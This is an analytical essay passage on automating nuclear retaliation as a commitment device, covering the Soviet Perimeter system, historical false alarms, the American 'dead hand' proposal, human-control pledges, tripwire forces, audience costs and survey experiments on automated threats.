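A human delegate has some of the same reasons to hold back as the leader he replaces. An officer who receives launch authority because his country has been destroyed can't save it by retaliating. He might refuse to launch on moral grounds, or because he doubts the evidence. A working machine wouldn't refuse for either reason, so its threat is more certain to be carried out, but its mistakes are also harder to stop.

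Deterrence may survive the possibility that officers will refuse to launch. With the payoffs used earlier, a challenger should hold back if the chance of retaliation is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Suppose three officers must all agree to launch, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of obeying. The chance of retaliation is then 12.5 percent, which is still high enough to deter the challenger. If each officer has only a 40 percent chance of obeying, it falls to about 6 percent, which is too low.

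Soviet practice left room for leaders to make this kind of judgment. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that they might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, if they thought it was an accident. McNamara feared that an American commander would misread such an event. A machine can make this allowance only if its designers choose in advance how many explosions it should ignore.

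### How Perimeter works

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was the Soviet answer to an attack that killed the leadership. The most detailed accounts come from Blair, Podvig, Thompson's interviews with the former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped build it, and a 1992 interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Together they suggest this sequence:

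1. **Activation.** The system is normally off. In a crisis, the leadership issues a preliminary command, which allows launch orders to pass through the communications network but is not itself a launch order. Blair describes the General Staff sending part of the unlocking codes to a radio bunker south of Moscow.
2. **Sensing.** Instruments look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and excess air pressure, and Thompson adds seismic sensors.
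3. **Checking for leaders.** The system tests its links to the General Staff. If they still work and no more signs of attack appear for a period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it assumes that somebody in authority is alive and shuts down.
4. **Transfer.** If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. This could be a minister sent there during the crisis or a junior officer.
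5. **Launch.** If the people in the bunker go ahead, command rockets take off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. According to Blair, those missiles can then fire without any action by their own crews.

American intelligence watched a test of the last step on November 13, 1984, but apparently didn't understand it. A command rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka. The launches were 40 minutes apart and looked unremarkable at the time. Blair later reconstructed the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed the main details.

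The accounts disagree about the fourth step. Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that nobody needed to push a button. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. But Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985, and stressed that the people in the bunker "can" launch. He couldn't say whether he himself would have launched.

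Podvig's account supports Yarynich. Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss an automatic mode but show that it lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way. Documents written at the time are better evidence than Korobushin's interview, which survives as a summary based on notes. But Podvig says that no outsider knows how much freedom the operators had. RAND describes Dead Hand as allowing a launch without oversight from national leaders, and treats a false signal from it as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war.

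The system's present condition is also uncertain. Korobushin said in 1992 that it was off except in a crisis, but Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia kept it on combat alert at all times. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was in place but on lower alert. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* reports that General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, later claimed that Russia had modernized it.

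### Why keep it secret?

The Soviet military kept Perimeter secret even from the country's chief arms negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the Reagan administration, told Thompson he had never heard of it.

Part of the explanation may be that the Soviets feared the Americans would learn how to disable the system. But Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to let Soviet leaders wait, which is also how other former officers explained it. Without it, leaders had little time, because after the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion.

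Soviet officials considered a policy much closer to Schelling's public commitment. The documents Podvig describes include a proposal to activate the automatic mode in a period of tension and notify the adversary, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. The proposal failed to win enough support, but it is the clearest known case of a government considering the policy that comes out best in the models.

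An announcement might not have worked anyway. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first met with considerable skepticism. American officials might have dismissed an announced doomsday machine as propaganda or treated it as proof that the Soviet Union was preparing for nuclear war.

The United States was less secretive about its own backup system, which depended more on people. It kept aircraft in the air around the clock with crews who could order a launch if the command centers on the ground were destroyed. Thompson writes that it told the Soviets all about them. The Soviets could then see that the United States was able to retaliate after an attack on Washington, and the United States didn't have to reveal its instructions about who could order a launch.

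### False alarms and a friendly aircraft

On November 9, 1979, American warning computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and called off the alert within minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar caused the displays to show incoming missiles again, in numbers that kept changing and made little sense. Bomber crews started their engines before officers concluded that the alarm was false.

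The best-known Soviet alarm came on September 26, 1983, when the satellite warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Podvig says Petrov first checked for visual confirmation of a launch and then reported his assessment to a higher command center, but Murray, in *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*, says Petrov did not pass the warning on to his superiors. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust.

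The popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. According to Podvig, the alarm would have gone to the General Staff and then to a conference of political and military leaders, who could have issued the preliminary command but would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch. Korobushin remembered a more dangerous system, designed to launch before the American missiles arrived, but he too said that the Soviets did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact.

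These alarms are evidence mainly against machines that launch on warning, though they are often cited against any automatic response. A machine that acted on the American displays in 1979 or 1980, or on the Soviet satellite warnings in 1983, might have started a war. Perimeter would not have fired in any of the three cases, even in its automatic mode, because there were no explosions to detect. A machine connected directly to the American satellites and radars would also have avoided the 1979 and 1980 mistakes, since those sensors were working, though it might have made others.

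A human veto does not always offer much protection. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery, and the Tornado's signal identifying it as friendly was not working. The Patriot operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognizing threats rather than false alarms. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot.

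Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, describes an experiment that helps explain such mistakes. Pilots said they wouldn't trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, then told the experimenters there had been other evidence when there hadn't. Someone with this bias may honestly report having checked the machine.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

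Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, think the greater danger is having too little time. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), they observe that Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine missiles about 15. They warn that a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. A president might be unable to understand a warning and give an order in that time, and a rival who realized this might be tempted to attack.

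They consider three other remedies: building forces that could better survive an attack, attacking first on strong evidence that an enemy is about to strike, and putting American missiles close enough to rivals to frighten them into negotiating. Their fourth option is an artificial intelligence system. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, pick the appropriate response and direct the forces to carry it out. Unlike Perimeter, it wouldn't have to wait for a nuclear explosion.

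*Whither Skynet* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes the premise that warning times have collapsed. Russia's Avangard hypersonic glider is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight and so gives the president more time. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades, so that threat is not new. O'Brien also argues that an automated launch system would have to work when its information was worst, because an enemy would feed it false data before the war and destroy its sensors once the war began. The Go-playing computer that Lowther and McGiffin mention did not face this problem, because a Go player can always see where the pieces are.

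Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Field interviewed, thinks the United States has little need for such a system while enough of its weapons could survive a first strike. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike means the country has already suffered the first. That is true, but launching faster would not stop missiles already in flight, and submarines at sea can retaliate even if no one acts within six minutes.

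An attack could also kill the president before he can give an order, but solving this separate problem doesn't require a fast machine. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, or letters of last resort, the sealed orders that British prime ministers write for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. Such a letter is a preset instruction, but a person carries it out. A rival doesn't know whether the letter orders retaliation, so it can't count on restraint.

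Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks. Their revised system has a manual mode, which only advises the president, and an automatic mode, which can authorize his preselected response. Several different algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and a human would be brought in if they disagreed. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary that he had done so.

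This is close to the idea that the Soviet leadership declined to adopt in the 1980s, and it makes the proposal a commitment device instead of just a faster way to launch. It also brings back the problem of proving to the adversary that the switch is on and that nobody will turn it off. The authors say their approach does not give artificial intelligence decision-making authority, since the president chooses the responses beforehand. But in automatic mode the system would still decide whether an attack was under way and which of the president's chosen responses applied.

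They also mention an older American device, the Special Weapons Emergency Separation System on early B-52 bombers. If enemy defenses incapacitated the crew, it would detonate the nuclear weapons when the aircraft fell below a set altitude. The United States was therefore willing to automate the final step of an attack that humans had already ordered, which is a much smaller delegation than letting a machine decide whether to begin one.

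### Human-control pledges as of late 2026

American policy now disfavors a "dead hand" system. In section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that positive human action is required to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An automatic launch mode would be hard to reconcile with that principle. But the section is a statement of policy without penalties, and a later Congress could replace it.

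In 2022 Britain and France joined the United States in promising human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that China's agreement was a valuable first step but that much work remained. Russia has made no comparable pledge. Its 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use after reliable data on a massive air or missile launch, though Podvig cautions that this provision may be meant to create uncertainty and is not necessarily the preferred plan.

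The US-China statement is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. The United States is adding AI to the systems that produce this information. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software meant to reduce false missile tracks, and Pentagon plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. Human operators still interpret the warnings. If they come to accept the software's output without question, a president could keep formal control of the decision but have little independent basis for it.

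Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The principle alone would allow Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, because an officer makes the final choice, and it would also allow Eisenhower's predelegation. A state that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to specify which human decides, on what evidence and with how much time.

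### Judging motives and effects from a few cases

The evidence about motives is best for the United States, because records of Eisenhower's meetings and drafts have survived. They show that he wanted to guarantee retaliation and worried about giving away too much authority, with little sign that he wanted the delegation itself to frighten the Soviet Union. The Soviet evidence is weaker because former officers had an obvious reason to describe a doomsday system as a safeguard against rash decisions. However, the system's secrecy and the rejected proposal to notify the adversary support their account.

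The cases provide almost no evidence about whether automated threats deter. Perimeter can't explain the absence of a Soviet-American war, because American leaders apparently didn't know about it. Lowther and McGiffin, however, claim that Washington learned of Perimeter and signaled that it would not directly target Soviet leaders, which would be an important success for deterrence. They give no date or source, and the claim is unlikely to be true for most of the Reagan years because Shultz didn't know about the system.

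Perimeter's safety record is also less reassuring than it looks. The system has existed for about 40 years without an accidental launch, as far as anyone outside Russia knows. Even if it had run continuously, that record would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an annual accident rate as high as 7 percent. It was probably off for most of that period, so the record is even weaker evidence of how it would behave in a crisis.

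Governments' reluctance to announce automatic retaliation is some evidence that they think its drawbacks are greater than the simple models imply. But they may also have kept quiet for other reasons, such as military secrecy or fear of upsetting allies. And if a government made such a threat privately and its rival backed down, both would have good reason not to publish the records.

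## Evidence on troops, public promises and other ways to commit

States had ways to commit themselves long before they could hand a decision to a machine. They station troops where an attacker would have to kill them, make threats in public, or destroy their own means of retreat. Researchers have studied troop deployments and public threats using archives and experiments, and their findings give some idea of how well commitment works outside the models.

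The political scientist James Fearon divided such signals into two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A state *sinks costs* when it spends money up front that it can't recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilizing an army. It *ties its hands* when it does something that takes little spending at first but would leave it worse off if it later backed down. Sterbenz and Trager point out that many real signals do both. Mobilization is expensive, and it also makes war relatively more attractive because the troops are already in place.

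In the earlier game of Chicken, a state whose rival stands firm loses 1 by backing down and 10 by fighting. If it has already spent 2 on mobilization, it loses 3 or 12, so it still prefers to back down. The spending helps only if the rival was unsure of these payoffs and takes it as a sign that the state cares more than it seemed to. A penalty for backing down would make the state prefer to fight only if the penalty exceeded 9. A machine that nobody can stop commits the state without a penalty, because it removes the option of backing down.

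Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands to sinking costs, even though tying their hands makes it harder to back down and makes war more likely. If the rival yields, a leader who tied their hands avoids the penalty for backing down, but a leader who sank costs has still incurred them.

### Troops as a tripwire

A tripwire force is a group of troops too small to stop or seriously slow an attack. Schelling's example was the American garrison in West Berlin, which could not have defended the city. He expected that if its soldiers were killed, national pride and the fear of looking weak would force the US government to join the conflict.

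Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt this for two reasons. First, the public may not demand a war. By October 1941 German submarines had attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers after losing men in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. Second, an attacker that expects the defender to intervene may still attack, hoping to finish before reinforcements arrive. Strategists call this a *fait accompli*, and it can leave the attacker in such a strong position that the defender gives up on reversing the outcome.

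Their best evidence comes from Korea. When Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South in March 1949, Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. In April 1950 Stalin approved a plan to win within days, before the Americans had "time to come to their senses." He still worried that the Americans would intervene, but he expected the war to be over first.

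Other things changed between 1949 and 1950. Stalin had come to think that a war would help him control the communist world, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson had given a speech that seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defense perimeter. Reiter and Poast discount the speech, citing documents in which Soviet and Chinese officials dismissed it as a smokescreen. They don't claim that the troop withdrawal was enough by itself to cause the invasion.

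Their other cases are weaker evidence about small garrisons. They argue that a large British force in Belgium would have deterred Germany in 1914, but Britain had sent no troops. They also report that Soviet and East German records contain no plan to invade West Berlin, even as a contingency, so the garrison there had no attack to deter. That is a serious problem for Schelling's favorite example, though the archives might also contain no plans if the garrison had worked perfectly.

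Surveys have tested whether the public would react as Schelling expected. In *The Tripwire Effect*, Musgrave and Ward (2023) ran two kinds of experiment on Americans, one that varied many features of a crisis at once and one that used short fictional scenarios. They found that the effect was, at best, far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume. Their earlier preprint, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), reported that attacks on troops overseas raised support for escalation only modestly, and that the answers fit a desire for revenge better than a concern for reputation.

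Hot Air's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018) reproduces results from a survey that varied whether American troops were stationed in a country under attack. Having either a few thousand or tens of thousands of troops there raised support for intervention by about 3 percentage points, and an alliance treaty raised it by about 5.

A small effect might still be enough to deter. In the earlier examples, a challenger holds back once the chance of war exceeds about 9 percent. A garrison that added 3 points would stop a challenger that had put the chance at 7 percent, but not one that had put it at 2 percent. This comparison is rough because the surveys measure public support rather than the chance of war, and deterrence depends on what the attacker expects the president to do.

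Some research is more favorable to forward deployment. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism does commit a government to respond when its small force comes under attack. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) used data since the Second World War and found that deterrence worked better for American allies when more of America's military capability was on their territory, and failed more often when more of it was nearby but outside their territory. This fits the tripwire theory, since forces offshore can stay out of a war. But forces on an ally's territory can also start fighting immediately, which is the explanation Reiter and Poast would prefer.

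A *fait accompli* works because the defender reconsiders once the ground is lost. Automatic retaliation leaves the defender no chance to reconsider, which gives it an advantage over a small garrison. However, it does nothing to slow the attacking army, and the Korean case suggests that Stalin cared about whether his side's advance would be slowed.

### Public threats and audience costs

Leaders may also bind themselves by making a threat in public. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon called the political damage from backing down from such a threat an *audience cost*. He argued that democratic leaders suffer more damage than dictators because voters can remove them. Their threats should therefore be more believable, which might help explain why democracies rarely fight one another.

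Michael Tomz tested the idea in a 2007 survey experiment about one country invading another. Respondents disapproved more of a president who threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing than of one who stayed out from the start. According to Reiter and Poast, disapproval was even higher when respondents read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting.

This shows that empty threats are unpopular, but a threat commits a leader to fighting only if backing down would be worse for him than going to war. Suppose a president would lose ten points of approval by backing down and twenty by going to war. Voters would punish him for the empty threat, but he would still have good political reason to back down. Trager and Vavreck made this criticism of Tomz's experiment in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) and ran two experiments of their own that measured approval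 after every outcome, including war.

Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that when a president makes a threat and then drops it, voters may dislike the inconsistency, but some object to the threat itself. Their results suggest that earlier experiments overstated how much people care about inconsistency, and that how much each objection matters varies with the audience. A president whose supporters dislike war might even gain by retreating.

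Bluffing is sometimes good strategy, so it is unclear whether sensible voters should punish it. Game theorists have modeled which rule voters would choose if they could commit to one in advance. In one such model, voters should always be less likely to keep a leader who starts a crisis and then settles than one who left things alone, because this discourages reckless demands. If war would be very destructive, voters should also treat settling more harshly than fighting. This strengthens the leader's bargaining position so much that the rival always makes an acceptable offer. If war would do little damage, voters do better to reward settling over fighting, since leaders may be too eager for war.

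Actual voters may be unwilling to follow the rule for very costly wars. Scott Sagan argued in 2000 that even a vague nuclear threat could create a "commitment trap," in which a president felt compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect his reputation after the threat failed. A later survey experiment tested whether the American public would put a president in that position.

The researchers told 1,001 American adults about a fictional President Smith who learns that North Korea is preparing a chemical attack. In one version he only announces the intelligence. In another he promises an "overwhelming and devastating" response and says he will consider all military options, and in a third he explicitly threatens to use nuclear weapons. North Korea then attacks Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president responds with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

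When the president responded conventionally, the vague threat did not measurably lower his approval compared with making no threat, but the explicit nuclear threat did. After the vague threat, respondents disapproved more of a president who used nuclear weapons than of one who didn't, so public opinion would have discouraged him from nuclear war. Neither threat made respondents more likely to want a nuclear strike.

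The public seems to have understood the vague threat, since the 151 respondents in a follow-up thought nuclear use was about as likely after it as after the explicit one. But "backing down" in this experiment meant a conventional military attack, a much milder retreat than doing nothing. A real president might also believe in the trap and act on that belief, even if voters would have forgiven him for backing down.

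Historical evidence for audience costs is weaker than survey evidence. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found hardly any in crises since 1945. Leaders avoided threats clear enough to bind them, and the public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it was consistent. Marc Trachtenberg was similarly skeptical after studying about a dozen great-power crises. Selection could explain part of this result. If leaders expect a heavy penalty for breaking a clear promise, they will make few such promises, and historians will rarely see the penalty. Even so, leaders' reluctance to make clear promises gives governments little reason to count on them as a reliable way to commit.

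### Burned bridges

Burning a bridge makes retreat physically impossible, so the commitment doesn't depend on voters. It is the closest of the older devices to an automated response, although soldiers who can't retreat can still surrender.

There is little good evidence that the tactic frightens opponents. Hernán Cortés, the usual example, disabled his ships on the Mexican coast in 1519, but mainly to stop his own men from sailing back to Cuba. The Swiss and Norwegian orders against surrender were also mostly meant to keep discipline. Famous cases are a biased sample, since people are less likely to celebrate an army that cut off its own retreat and was then destroyed.

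*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) describes a less binding way to commit from ancient Greece. During the Peloponnesian Wars, enemies sometimes exchanged hostages to support a peace agreement. Either side could still break the agreement, but the other could then kill the hostages it held.

The Swiss and Norwegian orders concerned the defense of a homeland, where surrender may be almost as bad as fighting. If a state would lose 8 by surrendering and 10 by going to war, it gives up little by making surrender impossible. It gives up much more by making retreat impossible when it is protecting a distant ally and could walk away for a loss of 1. The historical cases therefore provide little evidence about the threats that are hardest to make credible.

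### Comparing the four devices

| | Tripwire troops | Public threat | Burned bridge | Automated response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visibility to the rival** | High | High, though the wording may be vague | Usually high | Hardware may be visible, but the rule and switch are hard to check |
| **Reversibility** | The state can withdraw them, but the rival may notice | A leader can reinterpret it, perhaps at a political price | Low | High if the owner can still reprogram it, otherwise low |
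| **Cost when activated** | The troops' lives, and war if the government intervenes | Lost support if the leader backs down, or war if he doesn't | A fight without a way to retreat | Whatever response the rule requires |
| **Dependence on a later human choice** | High | High | Some, since soldiers can surrender | None without an override |
| **Risk of accidental use** | Low, though a local clash could escalate | Low | Low, unless the rival attacks by mistake | Potentially high, since an error can trigger the response |

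A threat is weaker if a human must later decide whether to carry it out, but that decision also protects against accidents. Suppose that in 2 percent of crises a border incident looks like an attack but isn't, and that a government recognizes this nine times out of ten. The chance of an accidental war from such an incident is then 0.2 percent per crisis with troops or a public threat, and 2 percent with an automatic system that can't tell such incidents from attacks.

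Troops and public threats are also easier for a rival to observe than software (see the earlier models of observability). The automated response looks best if the rival can verify it and errors are very rare. Otherwise, a state may be better off with a weaker commitment that the rival can see and a human can still reconsider.

### Signaling with unmanned weapons

Unmanned weapons can change the other ways of signaling even if humans decide when to use the weapons. To make a threat believable in Chicken, the penalty must exceed the loss from war minus the loss from backing down, which is 9 with the usual payoffs. If drones cut the state's loss from war to 2, the penalty only has to exceed 1. If they cut it below 1, the state needs no penalty. Sterbenz and Trager note a similar pattern in Fearon's models, where a state that loses less from war can prove its resolve with a smaller signal of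 either kind.

Inexpensive weapons can therefore make a strong state's threats believable in an unequal rivalry. However, Sterbenz and Trager argue that deploying such weapons may also weaken signals about particular disputes. Sending drones requires so little sacrifice that it reveals little about how much a government cares, while sending soldiers may seem out of proportion to the stakes. Both claims can hold if drones reduce the sacrifice of war enough that the strong state would clearly fight. Over minor issues, though, the weak state may still doubt that the strong state would find even such a war worthwhile.

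Private diplomacy may not solve this problem. Sterbenz and Trager argue that a demand is persuasive partly because making it is risky, since the other side might form a hostile alliance or attack first. A very strong state has less to fear from either response, so its private demands are less persuasive. Sterbenz and Trager expect such states to stake their reputations instead, which makes it harder for them to back down and gives both sides a reason not to give way. Cheaper weapons could then lead to more wars, even though they make some threats more believable.

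In a more equal rivalry, where the other side can still destroy cities, the required penalty remains about 9, or about 999 if each side would lose 1,000 in a war. These states would still need signals that require large sacrifices, such as tripwires. Sterbenz and Trager think that putting soldiers in danger will become a stronger signal as machines make it less necessary.

This part of their argument holds only if the deaths of a small force quickly draw a country into a larger war, and the tripwire surveys give reason to doubt that. They have better evidence that drones reduce a country's losses in fighting, citing 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 with no pilot casualties. But this record doesn't show how the targets interpreted the strikes, or whether they would have conceded more to an opponent that risked its own soldiers.

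### Why states keep their hands free

Most of the models assume that a state will tie its hands if doing so makes its threats more effective. Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, argues that states usually refuse because they want to be able to stay out of "the wrong war." He thinks they generally prefer sinking costs, which can support a threat while leaving them free to back down, and this is nearly the reverse of Fearon's advice.

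An original example shows when each would be the better choice. Suppose a sunk cost *s* would persuade the rival as effectively as an irrevocable commitment, and that either one fails with probability *e*. After a failure, the state that sank costs can back down and lose another 1, while the committed state goes to war and loses 10. Sinking costs is better as long as *s* is less than 9*e*. If threats fail one time in ten, the state should accept a sunk cost of up to 0.9 to keep the option of backing down. If the loss from war were 1,000, it should accept a sunk cost of about 1 even if threats fail only one time in a thousand. The comparison favors sunk costs by assuming that they are equally convincing, which they may not be.

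Reiter bases his case mainly on the period since 1945. He finds that every alliance treaty from this period contains language that would let a member stay out of a war without clearly breaking its promise. In two datasets of coercive threats involving nuclear-armed states, he finds none that succeeded because a state deliberately raised the risk of accidental war, though the Cuban missile crisis is a partial exception. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, the United States feared that the deaths of its troops could drag it into a war, so it tried to make those deaths less likely.

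He makes the same argument about machines. In the book's chapter *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), he concludes that no state, including the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system, has given a computer the power to carry out a commitment to go to war. The better evidence on Perimeter supports him.

Reiter allows that states sometimes tie their hands under narrow circumstances, but only as tightly as they think necessary. President Johnson believed in 1964 that an alliance required him to defend South Vietnam, but Reiter treats this case as unusual. The evidence is less complete for automation than for alliances, because governments have had decades of experience with treaties and very little with capable military AI. Their past refusal to automate may partly reflect the poor quality of the available machines.

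If Reiter is right, few governments will want an irreversible machine to make threats. In the earlier model of mutual automation, a state facing an automated rival would accept an accident risk of up to 10 percent to avoid losing the dispute. A government that strongly values being able to stop would refuse to automate even at a much lower risk, so the prisoner's dilemma would arise less often. States that did automate would probably keep an override, or turn the system on only in an emergency.

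Governments might also want to appear committed while keeping a hidden override, much as Reiter thinks they deploy small forces abroad without intending to let those deployments determine whether they go to war.

A military may still automate for other reasons, such as faster missile defense, and leave humans too little time to intervene. Its government would then have committed itself without wanting to. Crises since 1945 have rarely got out of control, which Reiter attributes to governments wanting to avoid escalation and having the means to prevent it. A system that acts before they can use those means would remove the protection his optimism depends on.

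## Survey experiments on automated threats

Since no government is known to have openly threatened a rival with an automated nuclear launch, researchers have asked people to imagine one. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) ran three experiments in Britain comparing a nuclear threat that a human would carry out with one that a computer would. They mainly predicted that people would find the automated threat more believable and would therefore be more willing to back down, just as a driver in a game of chicken is more likely to swerve if the other driver has no steering wheel.

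### A Russian threat over Estonia

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

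In the human version, Putin makes the final decision. In the automated version, a computer makes it, and Putin announces that artificial intelligence will launch a weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

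Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether Britain should help cross it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO stayed behind the line.

The first study used 800 British adults recruited online. The second used about 1,060 and dropped the sentences about who makes the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The third used this softer wording with 117 Members of Parliament. Because so few MPs were available, each read both versions in random order.

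| | Study 1: public, September 2023 | Study 2: public, February 2024 | Study 3: MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line** | 12.3 points higher under automation | Higher under automation | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| **Support for crossing the line** | Lower under automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower under automation |
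| **Perceived chance of accidental use** | Over 13 points higher under automation | Higher under automation | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

### What the public believed

In the first study, 20 percent of respondents who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the human version. Overall support for crossing it was still between 42 and 47 percent, so many respondents were willing to fight.

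The second study found a difference in the same direction, but it was too small and uncertain to be statistically significant. This doesn't show that the softer wording weakened the effect, because two samples can differ this much by chance. The effect on belief is better supported among the public, since it appeared in both studies.

Belief in the threat explains only part of the public's reluctance. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) estimate that this belief accounts for more than a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down in the first study. Fear of an accident could explain some of the rest, and they suggest that this fear might help the side making the threat.

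But as with Schelling's faulty launch systems, a risk of war deters a challenge only if the challenge increases that risk. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by over 13 points if NATO didn't. So by the participants' estimates, crossing the line added no more danger under the automated threat than under the human one.

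Participants may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave way, or they may have found the situation more frightening. Either reaction would help Russia. But a government with time to compare the two risks might notice that staying out of Estonia offers little protection from a faulty machine.

Automation also hurt the side making the threat less than the researchers had predicted. It did not significantly increase how threatening Russia seemed, support for military spending, or opposition to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that views on these questions were already so strong after any nuclear threat that automation had little room to change them.

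The earlier paper supports this explanation by comparing explicit nuclear threats with a vaguer one. Before reading either nuclear threat, everyone in the first study read a version where Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. The explicit threats made people see Russia as more dangerous and want more defense spending, whether or not a computer was involved. A state that automates its threat may therefore provoke a political backlash mostly by mentioning nuclear weapons.

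### Why MPs backed down without believing the threat more

MPs were less willing to cross the line under the automated threat, even though they thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either threat. This fits poorly with the theory that people back down because they find the automated threat more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, one of which is that MPs had the same best guess about both threats but were less sure of it for the automated one, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a person who can't rule out an infinitely bad outcome does best to avoid it.

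However, uncertainty about a probability does not by itself make a gamble worse. If an MP thinks the chance of nuclear use is equally likely to be 9 percent or 69 percent, the overall chance is 39 percent, and the expected loss is the same as if he were sure of that figure. The explanation works if MPs dislike unknown odds more than known ones, as many people do, or if they expected a worse war from the machine. They estimated only the chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon, and a computer that can't negotiate might be harder to stop after the first.

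The second explanation, a political one, is that an MP who wants to abandon Estonia might more easily defend that choice to voters by pointing to an unprecedented doomsday system. In the Chicken model, automation would then reduce the loss from yielding without changing the chance of war. If that loss fell from 1 to 0.5, a state should yield once the chance of war exceeded about 14 percent instead of 18.

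This fits the MPs' answers better, because it doesn't require them to find the threat more believable. But it requires voters to be more forgiving of a retreat from a machine, which the experiments didn't test. Drawing on research on audience costs, researchers could tell voters that a prime minister had backed down, vary whether the threat was automated, and ask whether they approved.

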